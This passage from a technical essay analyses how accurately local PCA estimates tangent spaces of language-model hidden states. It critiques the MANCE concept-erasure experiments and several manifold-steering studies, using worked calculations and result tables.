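Hidden states may break nearly all of these assumptions. Tokens from the same passage are not independent samples. Similar texts form clusters with sparse regions between them, and in the theorem of Lim and colleagues, if the density in some region is a thousandth of the maximum, the permitted radius shrinks by a factor of at least a thousand. If the states are sums of sparse features, the dimension d may not be constant and the reach may be zero.

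The noise assumption is the least natural. A language model computes the same hidden state every time it processes the same text, so there is no measurement error. "Noise" here means the variation that the d-dimensional surface does not capture, such as the effects of minor concepts, and there is no reason to expect it to be equal in every direction.

### Illustration: how far 50 neighbours extend

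If N states fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, the volume law puts the k nearest to its centre within (k/N)^(1/d) of the ball's radius. Take N = 7,200, the size of the training sets in the language experiments of Avitan and colleagues, with d = 40 and k = 50. The result is

(50/7,200)^(1/40) ≈ 0.88.

The neighbourhood contains 0.7% of the states but extends over 88% of the cloud's radius, so it is hardly local. Halving the neighbourhood's radius at the same k would need 2^40 times as many states, for a total of about 8 × 10^15. These would fill about 65 exabytes, with 4,096 coordinates per state and two bytes per coordinate.

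The convergence rates don't apply at this scale. Aamari and Levrard's theorem requires the neighbourhood's radius to be at most an eighth of the reach, and the reach of a closed surface can't exceed the radius of a ball that contains it. The neighbourhood's radius can therefore be at most an eighth of the cloud's radius. In 40 dimensions, getting 50 neighbours that close would take around 10^38 hidden states.

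Real clouds are uneven, which makes the problem less severe. In a 40-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which is denser in the middle, the 50th nearest neighbour of the central point is 74% as far away as a typical point. Unequal variances help more. If 10 of the 40 directions carry nearly all the spread, the neighbourhood extends over about 61% of the cloud in those directions. It still covers the full width of the other 30, so any bending along them directly distorts the estimate.

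Clustering can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the 7,200 states form 72 clusters of 100, each with a tenth of the radius of the whole cloud. A state's 50 nearest neighbours usually lie in its own cluster, within a tenth of the cloud's radius. But they make up half of that cluster and extend over 98% of its radius, so local PCA describes the cluster's shape. This still gives a good enough tangent estimate if the surface bends only over distances much larger than a cluster.

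### Illustration: how far noise tilts the estimate

Even on a flat surface, noise tilts the estimate when there are few neighbours and many coordinates. Statisticians study this case with the spiked covariance model, in which noise is equal in all D directions and a few directions have extra variance. Debashis Paul published the large-sample formula for the tilt in 2007, and Boaz Nadler derived it by matrix perturbation theory in 2008. Kaslovsky and Meyer say their results reduce to Nadler's when there is no curvature.

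Let λ be the variance along one tangent direction divided by the noise variance per coordinate, and let γ = D/k. Then

cos²θ = (1 − γ/λ²)/(1 + γ/λ) if λ > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

If D = 4,096, k = 100, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation that is 5% of the tangent standard deviation, then γ = 40.96 and λ = 1/0.05² = 400, so cos²θ is 0.907 and the tilt is about 18°. A rough calculation gives the same angle. The noise has a length of 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 in units of the tangent standard deviation, averaging over 100 neighbours divides it by 10, and arctan 0.32 is about 18°.

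If λ falls below √γ, which is 6.4 here, the sample direction is essentially unrelated to the true one. This happens when the noise in each coordinate exceeds about 40% of the tangent standard deviation.

The 18° figure applies to a single tangent direction, and the largest principal angle is greater when there are many. With 40 equally important directions and only 100 neighbours, some combination of those directions has by chance only about 15% of its true variance in the sample, so the same noise tilts it by about 40°. Using 500 neighbours reduces the largest angle to about 11° and, by the volume law, increases the neighbourhood's radius by only 4%.

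More neighbours help here because equal noise adds the same variance to every direction, which on average leaves their order by variance unchanged. Uneven noise can change that order. Noise of 5% in 4,096 coordinates has a total variance of 10.24. If all of it lay in eight normal directions, each would have a variance of 1.28, compared with 1 for each tangent direction. Local PCA with r = 40 would then keep those eight normal directions and drop eight tangent directions, so the largest principal angle would be 90° however many neighbours there were.

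### What reduces the error

A larger reference sample helps most when k grows with it. Increasing the sample from 7,200 to 72,000 states and k from 50 to 500 leaves the neighborhood radius at 88% of the cloud's radius but reduces the tilt from equal noise by more than a factor of three.

Running a global PCA before the local one removes coordinates that carry mostly noise. In the last illustration, reducing 4,096 coordinates to 500 would cut the tilt of a single direction from 18° to about 6° if the 500 contain the whole tangent space. If they miss 10% of the squared length of some tangent direction, that direction is off by at least 18°, which cancels the gain. This is a real risk for hidden states, since Anderson needed between 235 and 501 directions to capture 95% of the variance, and a direction with little variance overall can still matter locally.

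Shrinkage, a standard remedy for noisy covariance matrices, does not always improve a tangent estimate. The version that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004 averages the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. This changes the variances but not the principal directions, so the estimated tangent space stays the same at a fixed rank. It can still help a method such as MANCE, which weights each direction by its singular value. Averaging the local covariance with that of the whole point cloud does change the directions. This reduces noise, but it also pulls every tangent space towards the same global subspace, which hides some of the curvature.

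If the noise is uneven, a researcher can estimate its covariance separately and rescale the space to make the noise equal in every direction before running PCA. The estimate might use paraphrases of one sentence, if the researcher treats the differences between them as noise. Whether to do so depends on what the surface should represent, since a study of writing style would need to keep those differences as tangent directions.

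### Checks without the true tangent

One check is to split the reference sample into random halves, estimate the tangent space at the same hidden state from each half, and measure the principal angles between the two estimates. If each estimate tilts a direction by θ, and the two errors point in unrelated directions, the angle φ between the estimates satisfies

cos φ = cos²θ.

Two estimates that are each off by 18° would therefore differ by about 25°, so a researcher who observes a 25° difference can infer an error of about 18° in each. Because each half of the sample is half as dense as the whole, this slightly overstates the error of a full-sample estimate at the same k.

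Like the held-out check for choosing the rank, this comparison detects only random error, not errors that both halves share, such as those from curvature. In the example with eight noisy directions, two large halves would both keep those eight and differ only in which true tangent directions they dropped, so the only directions that looked unreliable would be correct ones.

Testing an estimate on held-out neighbours shows how much of its fit is due to chance. In the illustration with 40 tangent directions, 100 neighbours and 5% noise, the estimated subspace captures about 88% of the variance of the neighbours used to compute it, but only about 69% of the variance of new ones. The true tangent space would capture 80%. In practice, a researcher doesn't know the 80% figure but can measure the other two, and can compare estimators or values of k by their held-out figures at the same rank. A high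 held-out figure shows that natural states vary along directions in the subspace, but not that the subspace is the tangent space.

One can detect curvature by repeating the estimate at several radii and checking whether the subspace rotates. This works well on a surface of two or three dimensions. In 40 dimensions, raising the number of neighbours k from 100 to 400 increases the neighbourhood's radius by only 3.5%, so a stable estimate over that range gives little information about curvature.

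Small edits to the prompt can test a tangent estimate at shorter distances than the reference sample can reach. A researcher can replace one word with a near-synonym, record the change in the hidden state, and calculate what fraction of that change's squared length lies in the estimated tangent space. A random 40-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would capture about 1%. If a 40-dimensional estimate captures little more than that over many edits, it is missing directions in which natural states vary close to the point, even if it does well on held-out neighbours farther away.

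## Experiments that keep edits on an estimated manifold

The bounds in the previous section imply that a few thousand hidden states are far too few to guarantee an accurate tangent space. Restricting an edit to a rough estimate of that space might still do less damage than leaving it unrestricted, and experiments can test this directly. The largest so far is on concept erasure, and several smaller ones are on steering.

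### MANCE's edit rule

With MANCE, Avitan and colleagues test their prediction that edits on the manifold do less damage to other concepts, which they call the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. The method uses a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the target concept from hidden states. In each of 60 rounds, it edits every state x in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the probe's prediction at x and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
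2. Find its coordinates in the estimated tangent space, c = Bᵀu.
3. Multiply each coordinate by its singular value, turn the result back into a D-dimensional vector, and scale that to length 1. Call the result û.
4. Measure ρ, the mean distance from x to its k nearest natural states.
5. Replace x with x − λ⟨x, û⟩û, where λ = min(64, 0.1ρ/|⟨x, û⟩|).

Here ⟨x, û⟩ is the component of x along û. The multiplier λ makes the step exactly 0.1ρ long, except in the rare cases where that would require λ above 64. A new probe, trained from scratch on the edited states, replaces the old one every eight rounds.

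The shallow trough from the section on tangent estimation has singular values of 1.41 along x and 0.71 along y. Suppose it is moved so that the state lies at (2, 1, 5), and u is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Projection leaves (0.48, 0.64, 0). Weighting and rescaling turn this into (0.83, 0.55, 0), so the edit points mainly along x, where the neighbours vary more. The neighbours are on average 0.75 away, and the state moves a tenth of that distance, 0.075, to about (1.94, 0.96, 5).

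Avitan and colleagues write that the projection automatically weakens an edit when little of the gradient lies in the tangent space. Step 3 undoes this, because it scales û back to length 1. A gradient almost perpendicular to the tangent space therefore causes as large a move as one that lies within it.

The formula also ignores the sign of the gradient, since replacing û with −û gives the same edit. The state moves along the line set by the gradient, in a direction that depends on the state's position relative to the origin. If the state in the example were at (−2, −1, 5), the same gradient would move it in the opposite direction, to (−1.94, −0.96, 5).

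A multiplier of 1 would remove the component along û completely, and any multiplier above 2 reverses its sign and makes it larger. Avitan and colleagues describe the aim as reducing this component, but the average multiplier in the language experiments was 29.31, so a typical step pushes the component far past zero instead of gradually removing it. This may still make the concept harder to predict.

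The cap limits the size of each step but not their total, so sixty steps of 0.1ρ can add up to six times the distance to the neighbours. MANCE measures ρ from the state's current position, so the cap also allows larger steps if the state drifts away from the natural states.

### The 119 settings

The language experiments cover 39 settings, pairing each of 13 models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three target concepts. Each setting uses hidden states from the middle layer and one control concept that the edit should preserve. The control is profession when the target is gender, the preferred answer when it is sycophancy, and helpfulness when it is safety. The other 80 settings use CLIP vectors of celebrity photographs. Each of 40 facial attributes is the target twice, once with the five attributes least correlated with it as controls and once with the five most correlated.

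After each round, Avitan and colleagues train a new probe to predict the target concept and measure its accuracy on test data. Leakage is this accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. Damage is the drop in accuracy of a probe for the control concept. They limit damage to 1, 3, 5 or 10 points and, for each method and limit, report the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. The averages include only covered settings, meaning those where at least one round stays within the limit.

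Two variants of MANCE begin by removing simpler traces of the concept. MANCE+ applies LEACE, a linear eraser that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE makes the average states of the two classes equal, so no linear classifier can do better than always predicting the most common label. MANCE++ also applies CovMatch, which removes the two directions in which the variances of the classes differ most. Without CovMatch, a nonlinear probe could still distinguish the classes by how widely their states spread.

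The table shows average leakage in the language settings, with the number of covered settings in brackets. The last column shows the number of settings with leakage within half a point of zero.

| Method | 1-point limit | 3-point limit | 10-point limit | At chance, 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 5 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (39) | 16 |
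| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.6 (39) | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) | 9.4 (38) | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) | 13 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) | 11 |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.6 (39) | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) | 0.6 (39) | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) | 32 |

INLP repeatedly removes directions that a linear classifier uses. IGBP moves states towards the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, uses nonlinear features of the states. Another table in the paper lists Obliviator as covering 13 settings at the 3-point limit, but the results for individual settings agree with the 39 given here.

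MANCE also improves other methods when it runs after them. At the 3-point limit, it reduces average leakage from 19.0 to 1.0 points after LEACE, from 15.6 to 1.5 after INLP and from 11.5 to 0.9 after IGBP. (These averages ignore the sign of the leakage, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

### How far to trust a leakage of zero

A leakage of zero shows only that one probe, with a single hidden layer of 128 units and at most 200 training steps, failed to recover the information. On gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the share of the most common label, but 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch together. CovMatch is a fixed projection of the states that LEACE produces, so it cannot add information about gender. The probe trained after LEACE alone must therefore have missed information that was there, and probes may have missed information in the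 same way where MANCE's leakage was zero.

The choice of round also favours iterative methods. Avitan and colleagues choose the round on the same test data they report results on, so MANCE has 60 chances to reach zero while LEACE has one. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a random error of about one point, which can explain small differences between methods but not a gap of 9 or 18 points.

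The damage measurements for safety may also be unreliable. In 10 of the 13 models, helpfulness accuracy changed by 0.0 points after MANCE++. This would happen if the helpfulness probe predicted the most common label for nearly every example before and after the edit, in which case it could not detect damage.

Sycophancy is a weak test of the hypothesis, because LEACE and CovMatch already reduce the probe's average accuracy to 56.3%, and always guessing the most common label gives 56.0%. They leave 14.8 points of leakage on gender and 11.5 on safety, so gender is the most informative language concept. At the 5-point limit, MANCE++ reaches chance on gender in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator does so in none.

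This pattern fits the hypothesis poorly. Avitan and colleagues expect the advantage of tangent edits to shrink as the intrinsic dimension approaches the ambient dimension, but their dimension estimates were about ten times higher for gender, where MANCE helps most, than for sycophancy, where it gives no improvement.

### What the unconstrained comparison isolates

AmbCE++ is meant to show what the manifold constraint contributes. It uses the same preprocessing and kind of probe as MANCE++, but moves states along the full gradient and uses one multiplier, 29.31, for every state. At the 3-point limit, AmbCE++ covers 30 settings and leaves 9.8 points of leakage, while MANCE++ covers 37 settings and leaves 0.0 points. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold constraint. However, AmbCE++ drops the singular-value weighting and the cap on each step as well as the tangent projection.

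They chose 29.31 because it is the average multiplier in MANCE++, and they describe the two methods as taking steps of the same effective size. But the distance a state moves is the multiplier times its component along the edit direction. Suppose two states have ρ = 10 and components of 0.02 and 1. The cap gives them multipliers of 50 and 1, so both move by 1. Applying the average multiplier, 25.5, to both would move the first by 0.51 and the second by 25.5, more than twice the distance to its neighbours.

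The full gradient also points in a different direction from û, so a state's component along the gradient differs from its component along û. Avitan and colleagues raise a related objection to global multipliers when explaining the cap. They note that the same constant moves a state much farther in a large Gemma model than in a small Qwen model.

Repeated steps make the problem worse. If AmbCE++ otherwise uses the same update formula, each step multiplies the component along the gradient by 1 − 29.31, or −28.31. If the gradient's direction stayed the same, eight rounds would enlarge this component about 4 × 10^11 times. The gradient changes as the state moves, so the growth would be less regular. In MANCE, the cap prevents this growth.

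The results suggest that the steps were too large, since a full-space method with a sensible step size should at least be able to avoid making its starting point worse. LEACE and CovMatch alone leave 8.9 points of leakage and cover 38 settings. AmbCE++ starts from the states they produce, but after further edits it leaves more leakage and covers eight fewer settings.

Three further comparisons would separate the explanations:

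- **Equal displacement.** Move each state along the full gradient, but by the same 0.1ρ as in MANCE. This would show how much the projection and weighting add once the steps have the same length.
- **A random subspace.** Replace the estimated tangent space with a random one of the same rank. If this works as well, restricting edits to fewer directions is enough, whether or not those directions follow a surface.
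- **A global PCA subspace.** Use the same leading directions for every state, again weighted by their singular values. If this works as well, edits only need to follow directions of high variance.

Avitan and colleagues report none of these comparisons in the main text or appendices, and they keep the strength of the singular-value weighting fixed. The global PCA comparison is especially important because, as calculated earlier, MANCE's neighbourhoods probably cover most of the cloud, so local PCA may return much the same directions everywhere.

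IGBP offers some independent support for MANCE. Like AmbCE++, it edits states repeatedly in the full space, but it chooses each step from the distance to the probe's decision boundary instead of using a fixed multiplier. It still leaves 9.4 points at the 3-point limit. However, IGBP also differs from MANCE in its probe and stopping rule, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tangent projection either.

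### Where the constraint makes less difference

On face photographs, the unconstrained method, AmbCE++, comes close to MANCE++ when the controls are unrelated to the target. At the 10-point limit, AmbCE++ reaches chance on 36 of 40 attributes and MANCE++ on all 40. LEACE and CovMatch already reach chance on 22, so there is little left to remove for many of these attributes.

The difference is larger when the controls are closely related to the target. At the 3-point limit, MANCE++ covers 34 attributes and reaches chance on 28, while AmbCE++ covers 20 and reaches chance on 10. But MANCE++ fails on some of the hardest targets. When the target is "male" and the controls include wearing lipstick, which has a 0.80 correlation with it, MANCE++ leaves 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE. It removes "male" completely when the controls are the five least correlated attributes.

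Restricting edits to the tangent space cannot remove this conflict. If natural photographs rarely combine two attributes, the directions in which they vary will mostly change both at once. An edit that changes only one may have to leave the region that natural states occupy.

### Steering along a curve of averages

Steering, unlike erasure, aims for a particular new value, so researchers can check whether the model's output matches it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares straight and curved paths between two such values in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts are questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. All edits act on the last token at layer 28 of 32.

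The researchers reduced the hidden states to 64 principal components and averaged the states that shared a correct answer. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average in order. They fitted a second spline through the average output probabilities for each answer to represent natural outputs. For each pair of answers, they took 50 states along the curve and 50 along the straight line between them, put each one into the model and recorded the output.

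They scored an output p against a natural output q by the overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcomes in common. A path's score is the sum of −log(overlap) over its 50 points, each measured against the nearest point on the natural curve. Dividing by 50 gives the average −log(overlap) per point.

| Task | Prompts | Score, curve | Score, line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, line |
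|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The curved path scores better in every task, by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0. For days and months, outputs on the straight path are still close to natural ones on average. But the averages include pairs of neighbouring values, for which the two paths almost coincide, and a path can have a good average despite a short stretch of bad outputs. Along the curved path, the most probable answer moves through the values in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Along the straight path, probability jumps between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes have more probability than any single answer.

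The two kinds of edit also differ in how much of the state they replace. Edits along the straight path replaced the whole state, while edits along the curve replaced only its 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. Preserving more of the original state could give the curve an unfair advantage. This cannot happen for days or letters, because PCA on 49 prompts finds at most 48 directions, so the 64 components include every direction in which those prompts differ. Since the curve's advantage is about the same in these tasks as in the other two, the mismatch is probably not the cause.

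More importantly, the curve uses information about intermediate values. A spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas the straight line uses only the two ends. A path of straight segments through the same averages would use the same information without any curvature, but the study does not include this baseline. For ages, with 91 averages along the curve, the segmented path would hardly differ from the spline.

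### From outputs back to states

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from a straight line in the first 32 principal components. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the fitted curve using R², where 1 is a perfect match. The optimised paths scored 0.77 for days (compared with 0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

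This is good evidence that the curve matters, because the search started from a straight path and its objective did not include the curve. But the R² measures the match only in directions in which the fitted curve extends, so a path can leave the curve in other directions without lowering the R². For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on unusual vector lengths, to keep it out of what the paper calls a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for this penalty suggests that some states far from the natural ones can also produce the desired outputs.

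The study's comparison of distances is weaker evidence. Distances along the curve of states correlate with distances along the curve of outputs at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Straight-line distances between states correlate less well with the output distances, at 0.36 for ages and 0.89 for days. However, if two open curves pass through the same values in the same order at roughly equal spacing, distances along them will correlate almost perfectly whatever their shapes. The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are therefore weak evidence that the two curves have the same shape.

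The method also works on surfaces. When prompts consist of long random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the averages for the 25 words form a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of a sheet fitted to these averages changes the predicted row and leaves the column nearly unchanged, while moving along the other coordinate does the reverse. Straight paths again produce jumps in the predictions.

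A last experiment uses a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. States along the fitted curve decode to a car moving smoothly uphill, while states along the straight line decode to blurred or ambiguous cars. These frames are direct evidence that the straight path gives worse outputs. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.996 between distances between states and distances between outputs, but they calculated the output probabilities from the distances between the states and the averages, so the correlation is not direct evidence.

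In all these tasks, the values have a known order and appear directly in the output. The researchers list concepts such as refusal and sycophancy as future work. The experiments also don't measure whether an edit preserves other information in the state, which is the central question for MANCE.

### Steering a belief about numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) steered a concept that has two continuous parameters. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the mean μ varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation σ was fixed at 100, the hidden states traced a curve. They traced another curve when σ varied and μ was fixed.

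Sarfati and colleagues moved the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average last-layer states for 300 and 700, but the predictions spread too widely. Steering along a spline fitted to those average states kept the spread much closer to 100.

This failure is surprising, because straight steering ought to work in the last layer if the model's predictions are exactly normal. The model normalises the length of the state, then computes its logits (log-probabilities up to a constant) with a linear map. The log-probability of a number n under a normal distribution is −(n − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives −(n − 500)²/(2σ²) plus another constant, which is the log-probability under a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread.

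Normalisation changes this only slightly. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is shorter than either, so normalisation scales its logits up, which makes the predicted distribution narrower. The observed distribution was wider, probably because the model's log-probabilities don't follow the parabola far from the mean. A normal distribution with mean 300 and spread 100 gives 700 a probability of about one in a million, and training does little to make such small probabilities accurate. If the log-probabilities fall linearly with distance from the mean, the average of the two vectors' log-probabilities is nearly flat between 300 and 700.

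The model also makes wide predictions without steering when the evidence changes. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Straight steering leaves the curve on which σ = 100, but it may stay near the larger surface on which both the mean and σ vary. The steering result therefore clearly shows that the edit changed the spread unintentionally, but it is weaker evidence that the edit left the set of natural states.

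Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the mean from the hidden state, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. A classifier trained to separate means of 300 and 350 was less accurate on pairs farther along the curve, such as 400 and 450. So linear classifiers can identify the mean anywhere on the curve, but no single direction works for the whole curve.

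### Steering without a labelled curve

Splines need average states for a series of known values. Raval and colleagues' Curveball steering instead edits states in the coordinates of kernel PCA, which applies PCA to nonlinear functions of the original coordinates. Suppose states (a, b) lie on the circle a² + b² = 1, and the functions are a, b, a², ab and b². The sum a² + b² then has zero variance, so an edit restricted to the directions that vary keeps it at 1. For 4,096 coordinates there would be about 8.4 million such functions, but kernel PCA avoids computing them because it needs only the inner products between states.

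After an edit, the five numbers usually don't correspond to any state. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, but if a is 0.5, a² must be 0.25. The method therefore has to find a state that fits approximately. The closest fit here is (0.55, 0.55), which is 0.78 from the centre, compared with 0.71 for the midpoint of the straight line. With the weights that the standard quadratic kernel gives these functions, the closest fit is exactly the straight midpoint. Other ways of recovering a state would give other answers, so kernel PCA does not by itself keep edits on the surface.

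In the synthetic tests described in the section on single concepts, these curved edits clearly beat straight ones only at high curvature. This is expected because a straight edit already stays close to a nearly flat surface.

An autoencoder can also provide a curved path without labelled values, as in the steering method of *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. If J is the Jacobian of the decoder, a small change δ in the compressed coordinates moves the decoded state by a distance of √(δᵀJᵀJδ). A geometry-aware method adds up these distances along a path and searches for the shortest path on the decoder's surface. On the trough z = 0.1x², a small step in x adds 2% more distance at x = 1 than at the bottom.

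A fair test of these methods has to account for reconstruction error. If the edit replaces a state with the decoder's output, it also discards everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Adding to the original state only the difference between the decoder's outputs before and after the edit avoids this. The straight-line baseline should receive the same treatment and be compared at the same displacement or the same change in the target concept.

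### Vector length and angle

A simpler explanation for the success of curved paths is that they keep hidden states at a natural length while turning them through a suitable angle. If two states have equal length and are separated by an angle θ, their midpoint has cos(θ/2) times that length, which makes it 13% shorter at 60° and 29% shorter at 90°. If this shortening causes the unnatural outputs, rescaling each point on the straight line to the original length should fix them without estimating a surface.

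A hidden state's length matters because each transformer block normalises the length of its input but adds its output to the unnormalised state. Shortening a state by 13% therefore makes later updates about 15% larger relative to it.

This explanation fails in the last layer. No further updates follow, and the final normalisation removes differences in length, so rescaling a state cannot change the output. Rotating one state towards another in the plane they span passes through the same directions as the straight line between them. The spline's advantage over straight steering in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment must therefore come from directions outside that plane.

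At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the hidden state could still contribute to the jumps between days, because more blocks follow. But hidden states from prompts with the same template often point in similar directions. If the average states for two days had equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, their midpoint would be only 1.3% shorter than either, which is probably too little to cause the jumps. A rescaled straight line would be an easy baseline to add to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

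AmbCE++ more plausibly fails because its edits make states too long. If a state and the gradient have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a single step with a multiplier of 29.31 triples the state's length. MANCE's cap prevents such a jump unless the state is already very far from its neighbours. Rescaling AmbCE++'s edited states to their original lengths would show how much of the damage comes from length alone.

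## How estimation error carries into an intervention

If local PCA estimates a tangent space that is tilted from the true one, an edit within the estimated space still moves the hidden state off the manifold. How far off depends on the tilt, the manifold's curvature and the length of the edit.

### Tilt and curvature

Put a state at the origin of a plane, on the curve y = κx²/2. The curve is horizontal there and bends upwards like a circle of radius 1/κ. Suppose the estimated tangent points downwards at an angle θ. A step of length s along it ends at (s cos θ, −s sin θ), where the curve has a height of κs² cos²θ/2. The state is then off the curve by

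s sin θ + κs² cos²θ/2,

which is at most s sin θ + κs²/2. (If the estimate tilts upwards, towards the bend, the two terms partly cancel.)

Dividing the off-manifold distance by the step length s gives the off-manifold share of the step, which is at most sin θ + κs/2. Halving the step halves the curvature term but leaves sin θ unchanged. In the earlier illustration, 100 neighbours and 5% noise produced a tilt θ of 18°. With that tilt, the off-manifold share can be up to 81% for a step as long as the radius of curvature, up to 36% for a step a tenth as long, and up to 31% for a step a hundredth as long. Even smaller steps barely lower this limit, because sin 18° is 0.31.

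A share of 31% is far better than with no constraint, since a random direction in 4,096 coordinates has 99.5% of its length outside a 40-dimensional tangent space. But 31% can still be a lot compared with the natural scatter around the surface. In the same illustration, natural states have a standard deviation of 1 unit along each tangent direction and 0.05 units along each normal direction. With 40 tangent directions, a state's neighbours are about 7.8 units away. MANCE moves a state by a tenth of that distance per round, or 0.78 units. Of this, 0.24 units would lie in one normal direction, which is nearly five standard deviations.

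How far an edit tilts out of the true tangent space also depends on which part of the estimated space it uses. Suppose the true tangent plane is the x-y plane, and the estimate contains x and a second direction tilted 18° out of the plane. For a random step within the estimate, the off-plane component is typically 22% of the step's length. But if a classifier's gradient is (0.1, 0, 0.995), almost perpendicular to the true plane, its projection onto the estimate lies mainly along the tilted direction, and the share rises to 29%. MANCE's weighting by singular values counteracts this, because the same amount of noise tilts the directions with the least variance most, and the weighting gives those directions the smallest steps.

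### Sixty steps

MANCE's 60 rounds allow a path of up to six neighbourhood radii. Re-estimating the tangent space in each round largely removes the error from curvature along this path. For example, if the surface is a circle of radius 10ρ, where ρ is the neighbourhood radius, a path of length 6ρ along one fixed tangent ends 1.7ρ outside the circle. Correcting the direction every 0.1ρ reduces this distance to 0.03ρ.

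Errors in the estimates are harder to remove. If every estimate tilts by 18° towards the same side, the 60 steps carry the state 1.85ρ off the surface. If the tilts point in unrelated normal directions, they partly cancel and the drift is only 0.24ρ. If the tilt switches to an unrelated direction every ten rounds, the drift is 0.76ρ. MANCE is probably closer to the first case than the second, because it draws neighbours from the same natural states throughout, and a state that has moved by 0.1ρ keeps most of its neighbours.

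These figures assume steps of constant length. Avitan and colleagues use a step limit that grows as a state moves away from the surface. With a constant tilt of 18°, this raises the drift after 60 rounds from 1.85 to about 3.1 times the original radius.

The update rule can also reduce the drift. Each capped step moves the state's component along the edit direction by 0.1ρ towards zero, or past zero if the component is smaller than 0.1ρ. If the edit direction stayed the same, a component of 0.03ρ would become −0.07ρ, then 0.03ρ again. Moving back along a tilted direction also undoes the displacement off the surface, so a path of six radii could end close to where it began. In practice the gradient changes between rounds, so the cancellation is incomplete. Measuring each state's distance from the natural states after every round would show how much drift remains.

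Re-estimation can even add error. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steers two 8-billion-parameter language models using a linear approximation of the layers above the edited one. Recomputing this approximation at each of 30 steps took about 30 times as much computation as computing it once and was less accurate, which the paper attributes to drift from the repeated estimates. The approximation comes from the network and not from neighbours, so this result does not show that MANCE should stop re-estimating. Still, it would be useful to compare MANCE with a version that keeps its tangent spaces fixed.

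Another remedy is to pull the state back toward the surface after each step by removing the part of its displacement from the neighbours' mean that lies outside the estimated tangent space. This would also remove whatever separated the original state from the surface, such as the effects of minor concepts. Curveball steering, by Raval and colleagues, avoids that loss by adding the original state's reconstruction error back after the edit.

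### Too few directions and too many

An error in the tangent rank has different effects from a tilt. Suppose the true tangent space has 40 dimensions and the gradient is spread evenly over them. An estimate that keeps only 20 of them retains 71% of the length of the gradient's tangent component, so the edit must be 1.4 times as long to have the same first-order effect on the classifier. The discarded directions are those with the least variance, and if the concept varies only in those directions, the estimate retains none of the gradient's tangent component.

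If the estimated tangent space has too many directions, the edit can use directions that contain only noise. Suppose the estimate contains all 40 true directions and 20 noise directions, and the gradient is spread evenly over the 60. The off-manifold component is then √(20/60), or 58%, of the step's length. A tilt of 35° would do as much harm. At rank 400, close to the TwoNN estimates for the gender biographies, the off-manifold component would be 95% of the step's length, hardly better than in an unconstrained step.

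Weighting by singular values reduces this error. If the noise directions have a fifth of the singular value of the true ones, the share falls from 58% to 14% at rank 60 and from 95% to 51% at rank 400. With these weights, it is safer to set the rank slightly too high than too low, because weighting can suppress a noise direction but can't restore a missing one.

Projecting a vector onto a random 40-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space keeps about √(40/4,096), or 10%, of its length by chance. If a gradient keeps 10% of its length when projected onto the estimated tangent space, that is therefore no evidence that the concept varies along the surface, but MANCE would still take a full-length step.

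The retained length also determines whether the constraint reduces the damage at all. Avitan and colleagues' hypothesis compares edits that have the same effect on the target concept. If a gradient keeps a fraction g of its length after projection, the constrained edit must be 1/g times as long as the unconstrained one to change the classifier's output equally. When all of the constrained step is tilted by θ, the distances off the surface are roughly

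(sin θ)/g with the constraint, and √(1 − g²) without it,

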